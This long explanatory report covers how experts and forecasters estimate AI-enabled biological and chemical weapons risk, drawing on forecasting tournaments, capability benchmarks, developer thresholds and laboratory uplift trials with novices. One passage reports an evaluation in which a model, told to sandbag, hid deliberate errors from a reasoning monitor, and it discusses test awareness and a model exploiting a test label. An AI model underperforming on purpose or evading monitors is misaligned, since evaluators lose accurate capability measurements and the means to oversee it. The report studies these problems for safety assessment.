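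Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of each group did no better than a rule that assumes no change. That rule was hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and a forecast of no change is usually right for such events. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule.

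The tournament's most important questions will not resolve for decades, and the groups disagreed widely on them. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that biological risk experts gave a median 1.01% chance that a pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.012%, 84 times lower. Accuracy on the resolved questions does not settle who is right, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

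### Why one rare-event forecast can hardly be scored

If all four of Lugar's average five-year estimates were exactly right and the attacks were independent of one another, the chance of seeing none of them would be 0.836 × 0.803 × 0.799 × 0.729, or 39%. Over ten years it would be 20%. A December 2009 post on Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog about weapons policy, remarked that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the five-year estimates to be valid, but this treats probabilities as low as 16% as predictions that an attack would happen.

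Booker and colleagues conclude that the experts predicted poorly, but a decade without attacks is only moderate evidence against the experts' average forecasts. An imaginary sceptic who gave each attack a 2% chance over ten years, and so a 92% chance that none would occur, would have thought this outcome 4.6 times as likely as the experts did. Someone who found the two views equally credible in 2005 should have put about 82% on the sceptic's by 2015. If attacks tend to occur together, as Lugar thought they might, a decade without any is less surprising and the evidence is weaker still. One outcome can refute a forecast outright only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, and four of Lugar's respondents did give a nuclear attack within ten years a probability of 100%.

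Today's forecasts are much harder to check because the probabilities are smaller. The chance of a year without a large human-caused epidemic is 99.7% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. By far the most likely outcome for 2028 is no such epidemic, which would shift the odds towards the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.012. A tenfold shift would take about 190 such years. An epidemic in 2028 would favour the 1.5% estimate over the 0.3% estimate by five to one, but it would favour an estimate of 10% even more.

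Weather forecasters can check their probabilities because they make many forecasts. If it rains on about 30 of the 100 days for which they gave a 30% chance, those forecasts are well calibrated. WMD attacks are too rare for this check, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking accuracy on intermediate questions that resolve soon. One such question was when AI would pass the virology test, and within months the forecasts proved to be far off. The review calls it an open problem whether a good record on short-term questions predicts accuracy on long-term ones, and the tournament's results give no reason to think it does.

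Warnings are also hard to judge afterwards because people may act on them. Imagine 100 worlds in which experts correctly warn of a 30% risk of an attack over ten years, and governments respond by cutting it to 10%. Ninety of those worlds see no attack. In 70 of them there would have been none anyway, and in the other 20 the response prevented one. To people in any of the 90, the warning looks like a false alarm. Lugar published his survey to prompt this kind of response. He had co-founded the programme that secured and dismantled weapons in the former Soviet Union, and he wanted to win support for more such work.

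People can also use this argument to excuse any failed warning, so it needs evidence that somebody acted and that the action made a difference. The 2008 commission forecast an attack "unless" the world acted decisively, but it never defined decisive action. A defender of the forecast can therefore say that no attack came because the world responded, and nobody can check. The commissioners were still repeating the forecast in January 2010, which suggests that they did not think the world had done enough. The 2025 survey's design is better because respondents gave separate probabilities with and without named policies. If governments adopt compulsory screening, the estimate that assumed no screening no longer applies, so it need not be counted as wrong.

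### Who answers, and what counts as an attack

Lugar chose people whose opinions he valued and said his survey was not a scientific poll. Carl Bialik argued in the Wall Street Journal in 2005 that arms experts have a natural bias towards overstating risk, since greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. He also argued that politicians commission such surveys to raise awareness (passage reproduced in an appendix to Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024). The bias is plausible but hard to measure, because people who worry about a danger are also more likely to study it.

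The 2022 tournament also had a selection problem. Eight of its 14 biological risk experts were graduate students, and the organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. Williams warns that these experts do not represent the field, and the organisers suspected that they were more worried than most of their colleagues. The 84-fold gap comes from the final survey on extinction, which only seven of the experts completed.

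Estimates may depend more on who answers than on what is asked. Booker and colleagues reconstructed 651 individual answers from Lugar's charts and found that the type of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation. They could not trace the rest to anything the survey had recorded. They also found about three times as many answers in the range from 50% to 59% as in the ranges on either side, probably because many respondents wrote 50%. Some may have meant an even chance and others that they had no idea, but both answers raise the average in the same way.

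Small differences in wording change what a forecast covers. In August 2013 a nerve agent attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States and other governments held the Syrian state responsible, so the attack does not count towards Lugar's question, which concerned terrorists. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's current question, *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025), counts outbreaks in animals and plants, but only if somebody engineered the organism. A deliberate epidemic with an unmodified natural virus would count in the 2025 survey but not in RAND's question.

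Before a forecast can be resolved, someone also has to establish what happened. The RAND question requires declarations from at least two recognised sources, or a credible admission from whoever was responsible. The 2022 tournament counted uncertain cases as fractions, so if a panel of experts gave a 30% chance that an outbreak had come from a laboratory, it would count as 0.3 of a laboratory leak. Origins can stay in dispute for years, so even an actual epidemic might not clearly settle whether a forecast was right.

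Splitting a question into parts can also change the answer. Experts in the tournament rated the risk from engineered pathogens higher than superforecasters did, but when the organisers asked separately about laboratory leaks, state attacks and non-state attacks, the two groups gave fairly similar estimates. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have linked their overall estimates to the ways such a risk could arise, or that the experts had in mind a route the questions left out.

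Writers who repeat an estimate often drop its conditions. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cite the Lugar survey and classed 105 of them as uncritical. The environmental group Bellona announced a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act within a decade, but 70% was Lugar's rough figure for WMD attacks of any kind. Edieal Pinker's *An Analysis of Terror Warnings* (2005) gave the survey's 29.2% average as the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States, although the survey question covered attacks anywhere in the world.

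### Whether to use the estimates

The main argument for using expert estimates is that nothing better is available. Booker points out in *Elicited Expert Knowledge* that for rare events such as a failure of nuclear deterrence, experts may be the only source of information for long periods. A government that sets a biosecurity budget acts on some view of the risk, and an explicit number at least lets others challenge that view. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against the chance of a biological catastrophe, treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" but accepts that they may be wrong.

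However, a number can make what is mostly a guess seem authoritative. Pinker noted that most of Lugar's respondents put the risk of a nuclear attack between 10% and 50%, and that the top of that range would justify five times as much spending on defence as the bottom. The experts' past forecasts give no basis for choosing a figure within that range. *Framing the Questions*, by Scouras, also finds that published estimates of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism differ widely.

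As with Righetti's model, the objection applies most strongly to the estimates of the absolute level of risk. The estimates are more useful for comparing policies, because people who disagree about how likely attacks are can still agree that safeguards and screening would remove most of the risk that AI adds. They could all be wrong about how well those policies work, but that question is narrower, and governments and companies can test parts of it directly.

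## How fast dangerous AI capabilities arrive

The forecasts from Righetti's model and the 2025 survey are conditional on AI crossing the threshold, so a forecaster who wants a prediction for a particular year also needs the chance that AI will have crossed it by then.

### From test scores to a date

To estimate the chance that a dangerous AI capability will arrive by a given date, forecasters usually choose a measure of capability, fit a trend to past scores, extend the trend to a threshold, and put a probability distribution around the date it crosses that threshold.

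The Virology Capabilities Test, on which AI matched the top human team years earlier than forecasters expected, is an example. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% when SecureBio tested it for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). A straight line through the two scores rises by about 0.8 percentage points a month. If the forecaster sets the threshold at 75% (a hypothetical figure), the line reaches it in mid-2028.

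That date is very sensitive to the slope. If scores rise twice as fast from now on, AI reaches 75% in the summer of 2027, about ten months earlier. If they rise half as fast, it gets there in the spring of 2030, about 21 months later. The shifts are unequal because the waiting time is the remaining gap in scores divided by the slope. The distribution should therefore stretch further on the late side than on the early side, unlike the symmetric range "2028, give or take a year".

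Test scores may also not rise in a straight line. They cannot exceed 100%, so they must flatten eventually, and they can move erratically before then. On World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a few specialists have, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. A straight line through those two scores would put the next model at about 77%, but GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6%. The lower score may not mean that Astra knows less biology, because SecureBio leaves out questions that a model refuses to answer, and the two models may have been scored on different questions.

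Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, warn that past trends in AI "are often not reliable predictors". They also conclude from the field's recent history that deep learning tends to succeed where people can measure success, once it has enough data and computing power. If they are right, extrapolation is safer for tests with an answer key than for tasks that may lack one, such as judging whether a new design would work.

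### What developers found in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each use two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one concerns helping people with basic training make a known weapon, and the upper one concerns developing new weapons. In September 2026 both companies treated their best models as past the lower threshold but short of the upper one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 adds that the company holds its judgement "with some uncertainty".

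OpenAI relied partly on four tests of laboratory knowledge for its decision about the lower threshold. It based each pass mark on how human experts performed.

| Test | Pass mark | GPT-6 Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
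| Correcting unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so it counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound on ability. The model passes three tests when scored this way, but only two if refusals don't count as correct, because it then fails the tacit-knowledge test. On the virology test, the two scoring methods differ by 7.3 points, or about nine months of progress at the slope calculated above.

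OpenAI describes its classification as precautionary and says further laboratory trials might change it. A forecaster therefore cannot be certain that the threshold has been crossed, even though OpenAI already acts as if it has.

The distance to the upper threshold depends on the test. OpenAI used four tests, and GPT-6 Astra passed none of them. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the best score rose from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.40 for GPT-6 Astra. Two more gains of that size would reach the pass mark of 0.60. On a test of how viruses interact with their hosts, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.45, and at that rate it would take 15 more models to reach the pass mark of 0.75. On a third test the score didn't rise at all. A single step between two models is not enough to establish a trend. The pass marks are also provisional. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts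 on three of the four and expects to revise its thresholds.

Anthropic's results from November 2026 show a similar conflict between measures. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's account of an exercise in which teams worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, nearly double the 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A forecaster who tracks time saved would therefore see more progress than one who tracks feasibility.

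Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the upper threshold, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records that the company also changed its definition of that threshold. If someone forecast a date under the old definition, there may no longer be anyone testing whether a model meets it.

### Saturated tests and missing ones

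A test is saturated when models score so well that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models had far surpassed PhD-level experts on its biology questions, and that their performance in chemistry was catching up fast. Experts averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The institute cautions that knowledge alone is far from sufficient. By June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

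Once AI outscores every expert on a test, a further gain of ten points is weak evidence of greater danger. Most of the remaining obstacles to causing harm are things these tests don't measure, and trials with human volunteers measure some of them more directly. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests in the table because they may be saturated. That is sensible for a developer, but it would end the series of scores that forecasters were extending, and a replacement test would start with a single score and no trend.

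There have been fewer test results for chemical weapons from the start. OpenAI prioritises biological tests because biological attacks could be more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for both kinds of weapon. A forecast of chemical capability based on those results assumes that AI capabilities in biology and chemistry advance together, which the AI Security Institute's figures support only roughly. The dates when AI capabilities arrive matter much less for nuclear and radiological weapons, where the main obstacle is obtaining the material.

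### When the model distorts the measurement

Testers can see a refusal and correct for it, but sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, is harder to correct for. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

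The experiment shows that the model can sandbag when told to, but is not evidence that it does so unprompted. Still, a drop of the same size on the virology test would hide about 19 months of progress at the earlier rate, so the possible error is large.

A model could have a reason to underperform only if it suspects it is being tested, so test awareness is a source of measurement error. Asking more questions reduces sampling error but not this error. If awareness lowers every score, the average will be too low however many questions are asked, and the forecast date for dangerous capabilities will be too late. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

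A forecaster can include in the estimate the possibility that scores fail to show a dangerous capability. Suppose that scores taken at face value imply a 30% chance that AI has crossed a threshold, and that there is a 10% chance that it has crossed the threshold without the scores showing it. The combined chance is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 100%, or 37%.

Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to its target, without being told that there was only one. Some interim versions of the model learned that there was only one from a label in the test's software. GPT-6 Astra still scored zero on the test, which OpenAI has since retired.

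### Specialised models and designed viruses

Most published tests cover general models such as GPT-6 and Claude. Specialised biological models, which learn from data such as DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have produced some of the most striking results. In August 2026 a team led by Stanford University reported in the journal *Science* that it had used such models to design viruses not found in nature. *Scientists unveil first AI-designed virus* (Weber, 2026) reports that the team created 16 of them. The team made and tested about 300 designs, so roughly one in 19 worked, according to *美国科学家用AI设计出新病毒* (2026) by China's state news agency, 新华社.

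The viruses infect only bacteria. The team had deliberately excluded viruses that infect people, animals or plants from the models' training data. Oliver Crook, a researcher at Oxford, pointed out that the new viruses closely resemble natural ones and that only further experiments can show whether the method works as well for other kinds of virus. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued in the same journal that AI can now generate viral genomes and that the question is how to make sure nobody does serious harm with them.

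The result is more relevant to the upper threshold than to the lower one. It shows that experts with a good laboratory can use an AI model to make working viruses, at least in a simple and well-studied case. It is weak evidence about human diseases and almost no evidence about what a novice could do.

General models are also starting to design proteins. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to chosen targets, a common task in drug research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, 35 of the 322 designs bound (10.9%), compared with 19% in the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model. The article adds that specialised models still supplied the sequences and chose which designs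 to test.

On a separate computer benchmark, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, while 43.7% of a newer internal OpenAI model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. Nobody has yet confirmed that result in a laboratory. Still, a forecaster who looked in September at Astra's score of zero on the retired binding test would have had little warning of the November results. The tasks differ, because one involves choosing among near-identical proteins and the other involves designing a protein, and this is part of the difficulty with relying on a single measure.

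Forecasters have less evidence about specialised models. Researchers at several universities have warned that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Without these assessments, forecasters have no regular series of scores and must rely on occasional papers.

The two kinds of model are also becoming harder to tell apart. According to heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, that biology research model can use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. SecureBio asked a version of GPT-6 Astra without trained refusals to rebuild specialised biological models from the papers that describe them, and the copies reached 83% of the published performance. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69% on the same tasks. A forecast that treats access to specialised tools as a separate obstacle that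 is slow to overcome may therefore predict too late a date for the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Extending a trend assumes that research will continue at its recent pace, and AI systems that do AI research could change that pace. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, thinks Claude Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to be able to fully automate such research, but is not certain. Partial automation already speeds research up. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI makes AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps as much as 3 times.

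If capabilities advanced faster by the same factor, progress that used to take two years would take about 13 months at a factor of 1.9, or eight months at a factor of 3. But recent scores already reflect some of the speed-up, so a forecaster who fits a trend to 2026 data and then divides the predicted time by 1.9 counts part of it twice. Progress may also depend on computing power or experimental data, which faster programming does not supply. This probably limits biology more than mathematics, because biology experiments still have to wait for cells to grow.

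Forecasts differ on how far the process will go. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research and surpasses human ability during 2027. The scenario also has AI that can give terrorists substantial help with biological weapons by late 2025. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic and social effects will take decades, because institutions adopt new technology slowly. Both views could be partly right about WMD, since a threat actor can use AI without waiting for institutions to adopt it.

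Even the present pace is disputed. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its model's ability to speed up the company's research was in line with existing trends, and that the model remained well below the level of its human researchers. In November Mowshowitz, citing METR's estimate, objected to the company's decision not to declare that its threshold for automated research had been crossed.

A forecaster can combine the two sides' views by weighting each by its probability. Suppose the chance of AI crossing some threshold by 2028 is 80% if research accelerates sharply and 20% if it does not, and the forecaster gives sharp acceleration a 30% chance. The overall chance is then 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20%, or 38%. This is the right figure for someone who finds both cases credible, though few people on either side would give it.

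Faster research could also raise nuclear risk without helping anyone build a bomb. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up undersea sensing research tenfold by 2030. Over the next ten years, the field would make as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate, and the submarines that nuclear powers rely on to survive a first strike might no longer be hard to find. They offer this as an illustration and don't predict dates. The biology and chemistry tests described above would not detect such a change.

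### How far open-weight models trail

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so a forecast needs a second date for when the first such model crosses the threshold. The gap between closed and open-weight models is usually measured by how many months an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's score. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the average gap was about three months on general benchmarks. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind.

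The lag in dangerous biology could be longer or shorter than the lag in general capability. A developer can leave hazardous data out of training, as the Stanford team did, and an open-weight model trained this way would fall behind in biology while its general scores kept up. The lag also varies around its average, and a single release can close the gap suddenly.

Open-weight models may already have reached the lower threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed a similar threshold. With a lag of three months, open-weight models would have reached that level by August 2025, and even with a lag of a year, by May 2026. The lag now matters mainly for the upper threshold, where it determines how long safeguards on closed models have to work alone.

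### From dates to yearly risk

Let q be the chance that AI has crossed the threshold by the year in question. The risk for that year is an average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by q:

Yearly risk = (1 − q) × risk below the threshold + q × risk above it

The 2025 survey's figures of 0.3% and 1.5% can serve as the risks below and above a threshold, though 0.3% is slightly too high because it averages over both cases. If q, the probability of crossing the threshold, is 0.2, the overall risk is 0.54%. The risk is 0.90% if q is 0.5 and 1.26% if q is 0.8. Each ten-percentage-point increase in q adds 0.12 percentage points of risk.

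Forecasters often reduce the distribution to a single expected year. The table compares the two approaches for an invented distribution that gives AI a 50% chance of having crossed the threshold by mid-2029.

| Year | q | Risk from the full distribution | Risk if the crossing comes in mid-2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 0.54% | 0.30% |
| 2028 | 35% | 0.72% | 0.30% |
| 2029 | 50% | 0.90% | 0.90% |
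| 2030 | 65% | 1.08% | 1.50% |
| 2031 | 80% | 1.26% | 1.50% |

Both columns add up to 4.5% over the five years, but the single date puts the risk in the wrong years. It gives 0.6% for 2027 and 2028 together, less than half the 1.26% from the full distribution. A government that relied on the single date would see the least need for new defences while it still had time to build them.

Two forecasters can also share an estimate of 2029 for when AI will cross the threshold but disagree about the risk next year. If one is confident in the date and gives a 5% chance of a crossing by 2027, the risk for that year is 0.36%. If the other is much less sure and gives a 30% chance, it is 0.66%. Averaging the possible dates also fails if a forecaster thinks AI might never cross the threshold, because even a 5% chance of "never" makes the average infinite, though it hardly changes the median year.

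The same method can also account for open-weight models. Suppose that for some year there is a 50% chance that no model has crossed the threshold, a 10% chance that only closed models have, and a 40% chance that open-weight models have too. If the yearly risks in the three cases are 0.3%, 0.6% and 1.5%, the overall risk for that year is 0.81%. The 0.6% figure is invented, and the real value would depend on how well safeguards hold.

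Knowing q exactly helps only if crossing the threshold really changes the danger. For the virology test, q is already 100%, but the two surveys still differ on the risk. A better forecast of dates would not settle what the test result means for an attacker.

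## Whether test scores carry over to laboratory work

A high score on a virology test means that an AI system can write good answers. To find out whether those answers help anyone do laboratory work, researchers have to put volunteers in a laboratory, give AI to a randomly chosen half, and compare the results. The largest trial of this kind ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities in biology, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The trial bears directly on Righetti's estimate of how many people could make a known virus, and he was one of its senior authors.

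Most of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, and the other group of 77 had the internet plus the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

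Together, the five tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Three were "core" tasks, and the main measure was how many people completed all three.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Core: growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
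| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

### What the trial could rule out

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. If AI made no difference, chance would give the AI group a result at least this good about 76% of the time, so the trial found no sign on its main measure that AI helps. The result doesn't rule out a benefit, since two more successes would have raised the AI group's completion rate to 7.8%, above the other group's.

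The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When planning it, they had assumed far higher success rates, 19% without AI and 40% with it.

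The trial does provide evidence against a large effect. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the same counts, runs from about ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. Righetti's first threshold requires a ten-point gain on what seems to be a harder exercise, so mid-2025 models had probably not reached it.

Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. For the core tasks as a sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). These are the most informative numbers from the trial, but the model uses results from easier tasks to fill in for the harder ones, where hardly anyone succeeded, and AI may not help equally with both.

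If AI raised everyone's laboratory success 1.42-fold, Righetti's central estimate of the annual risk would rise from 0.16% to about 0.23%. At the top of the interval for that increase, it would reach 0.42%.

### Where AI helped and where it misled

AI seemed to help most with growing cells. Participants with AI succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison excludes everyone who dropped out and because testing several tasks makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance.

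Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because if AI helps more people to start a task, the AI group will tend to stay ahead at every later step of that task.

The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order correctly, because models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

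In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the DNA task for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and 12 of them, or 21%, had finished the task. That low rate seemed to point to a lack of practical skill, but many of the 56 had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their final attempt with a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part was as high as 41%.

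If all 60 people who ordered materials had started from a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, 32% of the AI group would have completed the task instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more able. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly worded questions, so the trial's disappointing result partly reflects errors by models that companies have since replaced.

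### What forecasters expected

Before the results came in, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict them. The last column below shows the second figure in each row divided by the first.

| | Internet alone | AI and internet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
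| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecaster overestimated the AI group's success fivefold, and the median virologist overestimated it almost eightfold. Superforecasters came closest, but their estimates were still three times too high. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The forecasts look more accurate when expressed as ratios, although a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed. Virologists expected the smallest relative gain from AI, almost exactly the 1.32 that the pooled analysis later estimated, and the other ratios also lie within the pooled interval. The virologists' large error was to think beginners far more capable than they were. The trial showed that people were wrong about novices' chances, but much of what they believed about AI remains unresolved.

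After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since the observed 5.2% was only four people and newer models make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. If a repeat found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

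### Why written tasks show a larger effect

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The lower end of that interval is almost the same as the upper end of the laboratory trial's. Both studies used models of the same generation, so progress in AI does not explain the difference in their results.

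Part of the explanation is that a participant solving a written problem may only have to copy the AI system's answer. The models working alone often beat the novices who used them, so on average the novices made the answers worse. In a laboratory, someone also has to judge whether the answer is right, carry it out, and work out what happened when it fails.

The multiplier also looks more impressive than the scores behind it. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post about the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. They outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The sample was also small. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did most of the written tests, and 47 with scientific backgrounds did the programming ones.

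Studies also differ in whom they count as novices. Some participants in the computer-based study had degrees in subjects like English and philosophy, while half of those in the laboratory trial came from biological sciences. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes a minimum and a maximum level of education for participants in such trials, which would make the results easier to compare.

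The same work describes the first trials, which graded written plans and found no significant effect. RAND compared 15 teams using models from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI tested GPT-4. Those models are so far behind today's that the results are mainly of historical interest. Before Active Site's trial, hands-on studies were pilots with ten participants or fewer. One, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tested staff who had never worked in a biology laboratory. It too found a slight advantage for AI that could easily have been due to chance.

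### Evidence from newer models

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied a model release in November, describes a trial with newer models. Twenty novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus, ten with Beam and ten with a rival model, Kimi K3. The average score was 6.6 with Kimi and 0.4 with Beam, but eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, so the whole difference comes from three people. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial cannot support that conclusion. No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot measure uplift, and with ten people per group it could easily miss a model that helps one user in twenty.

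Tests of the models themselves suggest why novices might still struggle. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests whether models can write complete, workable plans for routine DNA work. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a pass rate of 27% on writing procedures. If it had an independent 27% chance on every attempt, it would solve about 96% of tasks at least once in ten tries. It solved 36 of 50 tasks (72%), so it seems to fail some tasks consistently.

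The failed plans were usually complete and confidently argued, with errors that only someone who already knew the work would notice. The same model is therefore more useful to an experienced biologist, who might pick out the good plan from ten attempts in minutes, than to a novice, who would have trouble finding it.

### Tacit knowledge as a barrier

Sceptics often explain the gap between tests and practice by novices' lack of tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, separate judgement that experts could write down but usually don't from physical skill in the hands and eyes, and from practices that a team holds collectively. They argue that the single label hides large differences in how long people take to learn each skill:

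| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with a supervisor, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. Active Site's trial supports the first part of this claim. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, and more than half of the novices managed it in eight weeks without AI. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, so basic skills that can be learned individually may still be hard to combine. Jia and colleagues also point to the 7,500 students who enter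 an international synthetic biology competition each year. Many such students have teachers and well-run laboratories, so they are a poor guide to what someone could do alone and in secret.

Whether the barrier lasts depends on which kind of knowledge is missing. Better guidance should reduce the need for unwritten judgement first, because that judgement can be written down. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found models still comparatively weak where a task calls for an expert's sense of the most likely or best approach. Developers are now measuring such weaknesses, and measurement usually comes before improvement. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks built on raw experimental data, because tests that use images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily work.

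Physical skill is harder to convey in words, though a user can photograph an experiment and ask an AI what went wrong. In Active Site's trial, 60% of the AI group uploaded images, and those who uploaded more were no better at growing cells. This is weak evidence against AI's usefulness, because people may upload more images when their experiments are going badly.

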